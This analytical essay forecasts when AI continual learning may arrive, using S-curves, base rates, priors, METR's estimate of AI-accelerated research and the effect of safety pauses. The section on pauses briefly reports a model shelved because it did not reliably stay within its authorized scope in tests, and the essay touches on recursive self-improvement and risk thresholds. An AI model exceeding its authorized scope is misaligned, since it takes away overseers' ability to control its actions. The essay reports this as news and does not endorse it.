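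### Three points on an S-curve

Suppose the gap in the data closes, and researchers run the best available system through the same learning test once a year. The common formula for an S-shaped curve is

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where y is the score at time t, K is the ceiling at which the curve levels off, r controls how steep it is, and m is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling. Three numbers are unknown, so three points are barely enough to determine them even if the measurements are perfect.

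In this invented example, the scores at the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026 are 10%, 16% and 25%, and the threshold is 80%. Each score has a margin of error of 4 points, about the same as for the best system on *Continual Learning Bench*. All three curves below pass within the margin of error of every score.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 10% | 16% | 25% | | |
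| Steep curve, ceiling of 100% | 6% | 14% | 28% | 70% | August 2029 |
| Shallow curve, ceiling of 100% | 13% | 17% | 22% | 33% | End of 2035 |
| Steep curve, ceiling of 50% | 9% | 16% | 25% | 41% | Never |

The curve that never reaches the threshold fits best. It could describe note-keeping that improves quickly, then levels off because nobody can write down the remaining skills. But the low part of an S-curve gives almost no information about its ceiling, because the curve starts to flatten only when it is well on its way up. Technical knowledge about what limits a method is a better guide to the ceiling than the fit.

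Two more years of scores would help identify the steep curve with the high ceiling, which would stand out at 70% by the end of 2028. They would be less helpful for telling the other two curves apart, which would then differ by only 8 points, even though one reaches the threshold in 2035 and the other never does. A new method could also start a new curve with a higher ceiling at any time, without any sign of it in the old scores.

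Researchers could get a longer series sooner by running older models through today's tests. This would be of limited use for *Continual Learning Bench*, because its tasks are too hard for weak models, and researchers would learn little about the shape of the curve from near-zero scores for 2023 and 2024 models. Testing each new flagship model under unchanged rules, with human scores for comparison, would be slower but more useful.

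## How are gradual progress and a sudden breakthrough weighed?

If continual learning needs a method that nobody has invented yet, forecasters cannot use past scores to predict when that method will appear. They must instead judge how large the missing advance is and how often advances of that size occur.

### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI by size. "Business-as-usual" research and engineering improves systems in small steps. A standard breakthrough is about as big as the one behind OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model that began the line of reasoning models. These models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. A paradigm shift reshapes the whole field, as the transformer did once developers trained it on huge amounts of general text.

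They expect ordinary engineering to fix almost everything that GPT-5 lacked under their definition of AGI, from invented facts to poor spatial reasoning. The exception is continual learning, which they say needs a breakthrough, though probably only a standard one. They call it the most uncertain of the remaining gaps.

Their evidence that a standard breakthrough would be enough is fairly thin. They point out that the heads of the leading companies are paying attention to the problem, and quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in August 2025 that many ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" might work. Amodei is well informed, but his company sells models, which gives him a reason to be optimistic. Even ideas close to existing ones can go a long time without succeeding. The penalty on changing important weights was a modest extension of known methods in 2016, and ten years later it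 has not solved the problem.

Others think even a standard breakthrough may be unnecessary. Mark Girolami, a Cambridge professor, told Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) that models fail to learn from an organisation's experience mainly because of how companies design and deploy them, not necessarily because of a fundamental limit in the architecture. He has a financial interest in this view because he co-founded Devotion, which is developing a system that learns how a company works and refines prompts before they reach another firm's model.

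### What Khoja's forecast implies

Khoja also estimates a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an AGI score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth 10 of the 100 points, so a model with full marks in everything else would still need more than five points for memory storage. If it lost two points elsewhere, it would need more than seven.

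Khoja's forecast implies at least a 50% chance that a model will pass half marks for memory storage by the end of 2028, because any model that passes 95 must also have passed that milestone. The chance could be higher, since memory might improve while weak vision keeps the total at or below 95. But he and Hiscott see memory as the least certain piece, which suggests that the chance of reaching the memory milestone is not much higher than the chance of passing 95.

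His two figures also imply a rising hazard rate. The article appeared in October 2025, about 3.2 years before the end of 2028. To reach 50% in that time, the event needs a hazard rate of about 20% a year. Over the next two years, the chance that it still hasn't happened falls from 50% to 20%, which takes about 37% a year:

1 − √(0.20 / 0.50) = 0.37

At a steady 20% a year, the probability for the end of 2030 would be 68% instead of 80%.

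The hazard rate would be flat, instead of following this pattern, if the only thing missing were one idea that somebody is equally likely to have in any year. The rate can rise if more people join the search each year, or if several things have to happen in sequence, such as a new method for memory, better vision and then a public release. Khoja doesn't say which of these he has in mind.

In an undated note added when Khoja and Hiscott's article was re-posted, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the same figures. Keeping those figures with less time left means assuming a higher hazard rate. If no model has passed 95 by the end of 2026, the original rate of 20% a year gives a 35% chance that one will by the end of 2028. Keeping the forecast at 50% would require a rate of 29% a year.

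### Patel's case for gradual arrival

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) does not expect anyone to solve continual learning all at once. He compares it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed this ability in 2020, and developers are still improving it. Patel predicts that in 2026 companies will release something they call continual learning, and that it will be real progress. He thinks human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

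He also doubts that the first company to make progress would dominate the market. Competitors would get a good idea of how the feature worked by using it, and would soon copy and slightly improve it. A big lead in customers would also help less than it might seem to, because the first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a lot from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would rarely see anything new.

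Patel expects a long wait partly because of how AI companies spend their money. They pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models could soon learn such things on the job, Patel argues, most of this effort would be pointless. He accepts that for a common skill like using a browser, it is more efficient to teach the model once than to have every customer's copy learn separately. But he thinks much of a job is specific to one workplace, such as judging whether a dot on one laboratory's slides is a macrophage (an immune cell) or only looks like one. He is probably right about jobs, but the spending is weak evidence about when continual learning will arrive, because a company that expected it in 2028 would still want to sell a model that could use Excel in 2026.

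So far Patel's prediction for 2026 has come partly true. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, sells a platform built around continual learning, which collects feedback from a customer's applications and automatically retrains an open model on it. Patel was presumably thinking of bigger companies. In December 2026 Tech.eu still described the reasoning models that businesses use as needing repeated guidance, like new employees.

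Patel and Khoja are forecasting different events, so their dates conflict less than they seem to. A model that remembers a user's formatting rules and earlier drafts could earn most of the memory points in 2028, and it could take five more years before any model learns a job as well as a person does. Patel expects significant progress on continual learning by 2030. He and Khoja mainly disagree about whether one new method will account for most of that progress.

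### In-context learning and reasoning models

Both precedents are mixed. In the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, readers argued about whether GPT-3 was a jump. It had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as the previous record holder, which Microsoft had introduced only four months earlier. One reader replied that its accuracy at predicting text was roughly on the existing trend for a model of that cost. Another thought it probably wasn't a jump either, but pointed out that a model could be on trend for predicting text and still jump in something more important, such as reasoning or writing code.

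In-context learning therefore supports Patel if progress is measured by prediction error or by the years of improvement after 2020. It supports him less from the perspective of users, who could suddenly teach a model a task with three examples. It is also an imperfect precedent for continual learning, because OpenAI achieved in-context learning by making a known kind of model much larger, and Khoja and Hiscott doubt that further scaling will be enough this time.

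There is better data on reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures (Epoch's general index of capability, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the general index, Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At those rates, a forecast that extended the slower line for two years would have underestimated progress by 16 points.

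The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change. Epoch also warns that its other measures focus heavily on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer.

That warning matters for continual learning because reasoning training gave the largest gains where feedback was easy to get and reliable, and the feedback an assistant gets at work is often neither. A breakthrough in learning after release might appear first in programming, where tests show whether a change worked, and take years to reach work where nobody checks the answers.

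Reasoning models also blur the distinction between Khoja and Hiscott's categories. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Estimates for other tests and models centred on roughly ten times. On these tests, reasoning models, the standard example of a standard breakthrough, plausibly brought a bigger gain than the transformer, the standard example of a paradigm shift. Epoch stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain, and for the Claude models they range from no gain to a hundredfold. Still, the possibility is a reason not to make a forecast depend much on which label continual learning gets.

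Looking for both a jump and a steeper slope also helps in judging new announcements. A breakthrough in continual learning should produce gains that build on each other. In November's study of an open model that edited its own weights, they did not, because every session started again from the original weights (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026).

### How often technologies jump

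A forecaster who can't tell from the details of the field whether a breakthrough is near can look at how often technologies in general have jumped ahead of their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated in 2020, measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. It should reach 610 in five years. If it reaches 800 instead, it is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was also clear enough to rule out ordinary noise.

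*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and identifies ten events that caused large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. The average rate of these jumps was about 0.1% per trend per year, or 0.5% over five years, but they accounted for 14% of all the progress. The researchers picked trends they suspected of jumping, so these rates are more like upper limits.

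*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 had made a big jump at some point. He guessed that about 10% of technologies would ever meet AI Impacts' stricter standard for a jump, and that those would have a 1% chance of doing so each year. For AI, he raised these figures to 30% and 2%, which gives about a 3% chance of a jump within five years. He admits that the adjustment was not principled.

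None of these figures applies to the breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott describe, because that breakthrough is much smaller. Neither of the two AI trends in AI Impacts' study had a jump of even ten years. One trend includes AlexNet, the 2012 network that transformed image recognition, but AlexNet was only a few years ahead of that very short trend. The most striking result in chess was four years ahead.

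Advances as large as o1 must be more common than that, but the study did not count them, so the forecaster has to guess their rate. If one occurs in language models every four years, and a quarter of them concern memory, the hazard rate for continual learning is about 6% a year. If half of them concern memory, because so many researchers are now working on the problem, the rate is about 12%.

The study is more useful for what it suggests about how jumps happen. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Planes had been improving since 1903, but they couldn't break the speed record for the crossing until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. When one did, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped by centuries of progress at the earlier rate, even though planes had improved gradually, and someone following their speed and range could have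 anticipated the jump.

Continual learning may have a threshold like this. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model loses 1% of its remaining older abilities with each nightly update. After 120 updates it has kept 30% of them, and nobody would buy it. If researchers slowly reduce the loss to 0.1% per update, it keeps 89%. Customers might see the feature go from useless to useful within a release or two, even though researchers spent five years making small improvements. A useful product can therefore appear suddenly without a sudden discovery, so a forecaster who wants early warning should track the share of abilities lost per update.

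Jumps also tend to coincide with changes in the growth rate. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time. For superconductors, the record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but it matches what happened with reasoning models. If a decisive method for continual learning appears, it would be sensible to expect faster progress afterwards.

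### Counting the years without success

Another way to get a base rate uses only the time that people have already spent trying. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, developed it to forecast AGI. He starts with a rule from the mathematician Laplace, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n+2). The chance of failing for another k years is

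(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+k)/(n+k+1) = (n+1)/(n+k+1)

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of success within k years is therefore

k / (n + k + 1).

Davidson counted 64 years of failure to build AGI and looked 16 years ahead, which gives 16/81, or 20%.

This example assumes a definition of continual learning strict enough that nobody has met it by the end of 2026. Counting from 1990, around the time of the early experiments on catastrophic forgetting, gives 37 years without success and a 12% chance (5/43) of success in the next five years. Counting from 2021, the first full year after GPT-3, gives 6 years without success and a 42% chance (5/12). The rule doesn't determine which start date to use. Choosing 1990 means treating work on small networks as part of the same attempt, while choosing 2021 means assuming that the problem only became solvable with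 large language models.

Davidson's main objection to the uniform prior is that it is far too optimistic at the beginning. It gives an ambitious project a 50% chance in its first year and 91% in its first ten. It is also oddly sensitive to the length of a trial, since counting in months raises that 91% to 99%. (For continual learning, the length hardly matters by now. Counting in months leaves the 12% where it is and raises the 42% to 45%.)

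He therefore lets the forecaster choose a lower chance for the first year, guided by what is known about comparable projects. If that chance is 1/N, and with his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower it, the formula becomes

k / (N + n + k − 1).

With N = 2 this is Laplace's rule again. These are the results for continual learning within five years:

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1990 | Counting from 2021 |
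|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (uniform prior) | 12% | 42% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 in 20 | 8% | 17% |
| 1 in 50 | 5% | 8% |

The lower the assumed chance of success in the first year, the less the start date matters. Davidson favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for AGI, but a higher figure is reasonable for continual learning because it is a narrower goal. A first-year chance of 1 in 20 gives roughly even odds of success within the first 20 years.

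A forecaster who can't choose between the 1990 and 2021 start dates can take a weighted average of the two models' forecasts, as Davidson does with his own models. The weights should shift towards the model that gave the failures so far a higher probability. With a first-year chance of 1 in 20, the 1990 model gave a 34% chance of no success up to now, and the 2021 model gave 76%. Equal starting weights therefore become 31% for the 1990 model and 69% for the 2021 model, and the combined forecast is a 14% chance of success in the next five years.

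Davidson also tries counting effort instead of years. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% when he counts calendar years, 8% when he counts researchers' time, and 15% when he counts computing power, because he expects the last two to grow quickly. The same adjustment would raise the figures for continual learning, because much more money and talent are going into AI now than in the 1990s.

A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's method, calls the method useless because a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. The complaint applies at least as strongly to continual learning, which has no founding date like the 1956 conference that began the field of AI. The table shows how much the forecast depends on assumptions about the first trial, but a forecaster who refuses to make them still needs some starting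 point.

A more serious limitation is that the method ignores how close researchers already are to the goal. Davidson thought this made his near-term figures for AGI too high, because the systems of 2021 were so far from it. For continual learning in 2026, it probably makes the estimate too low. Researchers have shown lasting weight updates that preserve most older skills over short sequences, and agents that do better with notes. Someone who starts at 14% should therefore raise their estimate, though the formula doesn't show by how much.

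### One true scenario, or two open routes?

Most forecasters will give some weight to both gradual progress and a breakthrough, and will need a single probability. How they combine the two can affect that probability more than the numbers they put in. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a breakthrough arrives at a constant rate of 0.15 a year, compounded continuously, which means a 14% chance in any one year. Its probability within t years is 1 − e^(−0.15t). Gradual progress follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time has a bell curve. The median is 8 years and the spread, σ, is 0.5, so about two thirds of the probability lies between 4.9 and 13.2 years. Such a curve starts near zero, because small improvements need time to add up. Writing Φ for the cumulative bell curve, the chances within five years are

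breakthrough: 1 − e^(−0.75) = 0.528

gradual progress: Φ[(ln 5 − ln 8) / 0.5] = 0.174.

If exactly one of the scenarios is true, and the forecaster gives them even odds, the chance of continual learning within five years is the average of the two scenarios' probabilities, 35%. Statisticians call this a mixture. If both routes could work, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail within five years is 0.472 × 0.826 = 0.39, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 61%.

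| Years from the end of 2026 | Breakthrough alone | Gradual progress alone | One scenario true, even odds | Both routes open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 0.3% | 13% | 26% |
| 5 | 53% | 17% | 35% | 61% |
| 8 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| 10 | 78% | 67% | 72% | 93% |

The median date is in the second half of 2033 under the mixture and around the start of 2031 if both routes are open. Two forecasters who agree on everything about each route could therefore publish dates almost three years apart if they combine the routes differently.

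The mixture is right when the scenarios are rival claims about the technology. Notes and known training methods may stop producing gains well below the level of a good employee, so that only a new method can help. Or there may be no decisive method to find, and the only way forward may be a long series of improvements. If only one of these is true, effort on the other route is wasted, and the average reflects uncertainty about which one it is.

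The competing-routes calculation is right when either route could succeed and different teams are working on both. Historians will eventually describe only the route that finished first, but that isn't a reason to use the mixture, because the other route may have been only a year behind.

For an employer who cares only about performance, both routes are probably open to some extent, since better notes and better training methods can each help. Notes don't count in Samuel Knoche's question on Manifold, so someone forecasting it should drop the part of the gradual route that relies on them and use a slower curve for the rest. Keeping the 61% would include progress that can't resolve the question.

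A forecaster can also divide the probability between the two models. Suppose there is a 30% chance that both routes are open, 30% that only a breakthrough can work, 30% that only gradual progress can, and 10% that neither ever will. The five-year probability is then

0.3 × 0.61 + 0.3 × 0.528 + 0.3 × 0.174 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.39.

This forecast can never rise above 90%, however many years it covers, while both columns on the right of the table eventually approach 100%.

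The five-year figure of 61% also rests on the strong assumption that the two routes succeed or fail independently. A funding crash would delay both, and a general speed-up in research would help both. If the slower route succeeded only when the faster one did too, the figure would be 53%, the chance for the faster route alone. The figure could also be higher than 61%, for example if researchers abandoned a stalled route and put their effort into the other, but it couldn't exceed 70%, the sum of the two chances.

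The example also treats continual learning as having arrived once a method is discovered. If a company needs two years to turn the method into a product, the breakthrough must come within the first three years, and the five-year chance for that route falls from 53% to 36%. The mixture then gives 27%, and the two open routes give 47%. Patel expects human-level learning to come five to ten years after a first version. If so, a breakthrough in 2027 would barely change the five-year forecast for human-level learning, although it should change the forecasts for later years a great deal.

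The weights should also change as time passes without success. Under the original assumptions, if continual learning hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, the probability of the gradual scenario rises from 50% to about 60%, because three years without success are more likely if progress is gradual.

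## Could automated research bring the date forward, or pauses push it back?

Every forecast based on past rates of progress assumes that research will continue at roughly the same pace. Two developments in 2026 make that assumption less reliable. AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, which may be speeding it up, and some of them stopped training runs for weeks because of safety problems.

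### Kokotajlo's reply to Patel

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees with Dwarkesh Patel that today's models lack continual learning and that this matters. But in mid-2025 he gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2028, while Patel gave the same odds for 2032. Kokotajlo expected AI to become better than the best human programmers first and speed up work on new algorithms, though he did not claim to know of a promising method for continual learning. Better algorithms would then produce systems that could do the rest of the research too. At that point, he argued, an innovation that seems due in 2032 could come within months.

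*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows what he had in mind. In January 2027 a fictional company has a model called Agent-2 that never finishes training. The company updates the weights each day, using data generated by the previous day's version. Kokotajlo described this as a clumsy solution that develops gradually, as training runs go from weekly to daily and a growing share of the data comes from real work. He said that more elegant methods replace it later in 2027. The company does not release Agent-2 at first, so outsiders would not see the change when it happened.

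With a month to go, part of this has happened. Cursor updates its Composer model more than once a day, but Composer is a specialized coding model, and no company is known to update its flagship model daily. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October, a pace of months rather than days. Even daily updates of one shared model would be closer to frequent retraining than to an assistant that learns a particular customer's job.

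The scenario has done better on the pace of research. In it, Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress in January 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the real speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems.) He bases this on a study by METR, which developed the time horizon measure.

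### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks' work with the company's internal data. It compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. Since October 2025 they have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

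METR's overall judgement allows a slightly wider range than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a good answer.

The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are handled, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make its recent progress look more impressive. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a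 slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data well. A past jump does not speed up next year's research, so a forecaster who accepts this reading should use the lower figure of 1.63.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less certain of its estimate, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

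Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. METR's own team also disagreed about how to interpret the data, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

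Some evidence points the other way. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time horizon would predict. Naam and METR could both be right, since scores on clear-cut tasks can rise quickly while AI improves slowly at messier work, which makes up most of learning a job.

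### Six years of research at a faster pace

Suppose that continual learning needs six more years of research at the old pace, counting from the end of 2026. At that pace, it would arrive at the end of 2032. If research goes s times as fast, it would take 6/s years.

| Speed compared with the old pace | Years needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (METR's figure with all developers included) | 4.3 | April 2031 |
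| 1.5 (bottom of the interval for Anthropic) | 4.0 | End of 2030 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 3.2 | Early 2030 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 2.1 | Early 2029 |

None of these speeds quite reaches Kokotajlo's date. To fit six years of research into two, the average speed has to be 3, which is at the edge of what METR considers plausible today. His argument therefore needs the speed-up to keep growing. If the speed starts at 1.9 and increases by half each year, the amount of research done after T years is

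1.9 × (1.5^T − 1) / ln 1.5,

which comes to 5.9 years' worth after two years. Continued acceleration of that size would be enough.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, is more worried about compounding. However, she explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

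### Does the speed-up apply to new ideas?

METR measured how fast models improve on tests, which is different from how fast researchers find new kinds of method. Models improve partly because developers train them with more compute and partly because better algorithms make that compute go further. If compute growth contributes c to yearly progress and algorithms contribute a, the old pace is c + a. Doubling the total without any change in c requires algorithmic progress of c + 2a, which is

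(c + 2a) / a = 2 + c/a

times the old rate. With c equal to a, this is 3. With c half as large, it is 2.5. Cotra uses the same range. At 2.5 times, six years of purely algorithmic research would take 2.4 years.

Most algorithmic progress makes known kinds of training more efficient, though advances in continual learning might also count. Those efficiency gains show up in the index even if nobody comes any closer to a model that learns a job. METR's published evidence doesn't separate them from progress toward such a model.

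A better way to approach the question is to ask what the search for a method requires. Cotra assumes, as a simplification, that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour) × √(compute for experiments).

If compute stayed the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because ideas are getting harder to find. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that speeding up labour fivefold would be enough to double the pace of overall progress, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies a labour speed-up of around eightfold for the same result.

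In informal polls, staff at Anthropic reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence. The amount of code produced is not much better evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, including the assumption that each line of code is worth as much as before.

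The balance between labour and experiments could be different for continual learning. Suppose AI makes labour ten times as productive, and the exponent on labour is w instead of one half. Discovery then speeds up by a factor of 10^w, which is 3.2 if w is 0.5, 6.3 if w is 0.8, and only 1.6 if w is 0.2. Early work on a new method can have a high w because researchers can try ideas on small models. SDFT, for example, was developed on models with no more than 14 billion weights. Showing that an assistant still works after six months with real customers has a low w, because more programmers can't shorten the six months. Researchers can replay old records quickly, but a replay doesn't show how customers would have responded to what the assistant learned.

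AI helps much more clearly with testing ideas than with having them. CNA reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Anthropic's staff said that most of the acceleration came from assistance. A speed-up somewhat below 1.9 therefore seems a reasonable starting estimate for discovering a new method, though it could easily be too high or too low.

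### Research as a job that AI has to learn

Kokotajlo's argument could be circular. If AI cannot take over any job, including research, until it can learn on the job, then it needs continual learning before it can fully automate research, so full automation cannot produce continual learning. An experienced researcher knows which results to distrust and which experiments usually fail in a particular laboratory, and much of this is as hard to write down as the software engineer's sense of what breaks.

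Fully automating research may require models that keep learning, but partial automation could speed up research before such models exist. Kokotajlo's first stage is programming, where tests give quick feedback and an agent can get a long way with fixed weights and good notes. METR's findings also suggest this is possible, because research at Anthropic seems to have sped up a great deal without any model that learns like an employee.

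A weaker version of the argument, that AI cannot speed up some of the work until it learns on the job, is harder to dismiss. Suppose that this work takes two of the six years. If the other four years' work goes 1.9 times as fast, the total is 2 + 4/1.9, or about 4.1 years. If it goes ten times as fast, the total is 2.4 years, and no speed-up can bring it below two. Partial automation can still bring the date forward, but each further improvement in programming helps less than the one before.

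AI companies are also unusually well placed to shorten those two years, because they have experts on hand to correct their agents, records of thousands of experiments, and no outside customer to reassure. The first system that learns a job might well learn AI research and be used only inside the company.

### Would continual learning bring AGI closer?

Kokotajlo argues that automated research would lead to continual learning. Many people also expect continual learning to lead quickly to AGI. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI timelines on LessWrong, doubts this for the years 2026 to 2028.

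He starts from the two main stages of training. The first, text prediction, gives a model broad but fairly shallow abilities. Judging from the models of late 2025, he thinks the compute available in 2026 will not make models good enough at in-context learning to work around their other weaknesses. The second, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, can produce superhuman skill, but only in the narrow areas people build tasks for. He concludes that, at least until 2029–2031, AGI will require a form of reinforcement learning that works across all areas. He expects another big increase in compute in those years to make new methods possible.

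Nesov expects the first form of continual learning to resemble an extremely long context with little loss of quality. He thinks it could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would probably use adapters. A model with this ability would remember everything, but it would not automatically develop deep skill in something obscure, which takes targeted reinforcement learning. Nesov calls this the "first day on the job" problem, and he makes an exception for a system that could set up such training for itself.

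Another commenter objected that continual learning would greatly lengthen the tasks that models can complete. Nesov accepts that it could be very useful at work, and that the revenue could help pay for the larger training systems of 2028–2030. He claims only that it would not bring AGI forward to before then. He made this argument before METR reported the speed-up, which could help researchers find the missing training method sooner than he expected.

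If he is right, a working research prototype should raise the forecast for a public feature a lot, but the forecast for employee-level learning only a little. A low probability of AGI by 2028 would also not justify a low probability of continual learning by then.

### Slower growth in compute

Compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate forever, because chips, electricity and money are limited. Recent growth also came partly from reinforcement learning, which developers could increase much faster than their total training compute while it was a small share of that total. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total.

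The effect of slower compute growth depends on how much progress comes from algorithms. At the old pace, compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year, so halving the growth in compute cuts overall progress by a quarter, and six years of progress takes eight. If algorithms are now improving three times as fast, the same cut reduces overall progress from 4 units a year to 3.5, and six years of old-pace progress takes 3.4 years instead of 3.0. The actual delay would be somewhat longer, because researchers would also have less compute for experiments.

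Continual learning is more exposed to a compute shortage in one way, because each nightly update for each customer takes compute that the provider could use to answer questions. A shortage would therefore delay a public feature more than a prototype.

### Pauses and withheld releases

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and held its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September the Associated Press reported a broader pause in training OpenAI's latest models. The company said this pause would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer.

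Pauses of this length barely affect a forecast measured in years. METR's estimate of 1.9 covers the year in which Anthropic paused some of its training, so the company's pace stayed high despite the pause. Competitors can also continue while one company pauses, and much of the research on continual learning happens at universities, on small open models that such pauses do not affect.

Withholding a release can delay a public feature without delaying the research prototype, so it matters most for forecasting questions that require public access, such as Samuel Knoche's on Manifold.

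A coordinated slowdown could have a much larger effect. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Support from the main competitors makes an agreement more plausible than it was a year ago, but the government's opposition makes it harder to enforce. METR found no sign that progress at Amodei's company, Anthropic, had slowed by the end of October.

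Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate. The company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July.

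Suppose the leading developers agree to work at half the old pace for two years and then return to 1.9 times that old pace. They complete one year's worth of research during the slowdown, and the remaining five years' worth takes 5/1.9 = 2.6 years. The six years of research then takes 4.6 years instead of 3.2, which delays continual learning by about a year and a half.

### Stating a forecast for each case

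A forecaster can combine these possibilities by estimating how much research is needed, and separately how fast it will go. In this invented example, the amount needed has a median of six years at the old pace and follows the same kind of lognormal curve as the earlier example of gradual progress, with σ = 0.5. If the world has done R years' worth of research by some date, the chance that continual learning has arrived is

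Φ[(ln R − ln 6) / 0.5].

| What happens to the pace from 2027 | Probability of this case | R by the end of 2029 | Chance of arrival by then | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1.9 and grows by half each year | 20% | 11.1 | 89% | January 2029 |
| Stays at 1.9 | 35% | 5.7 | 46% | February 2030 |
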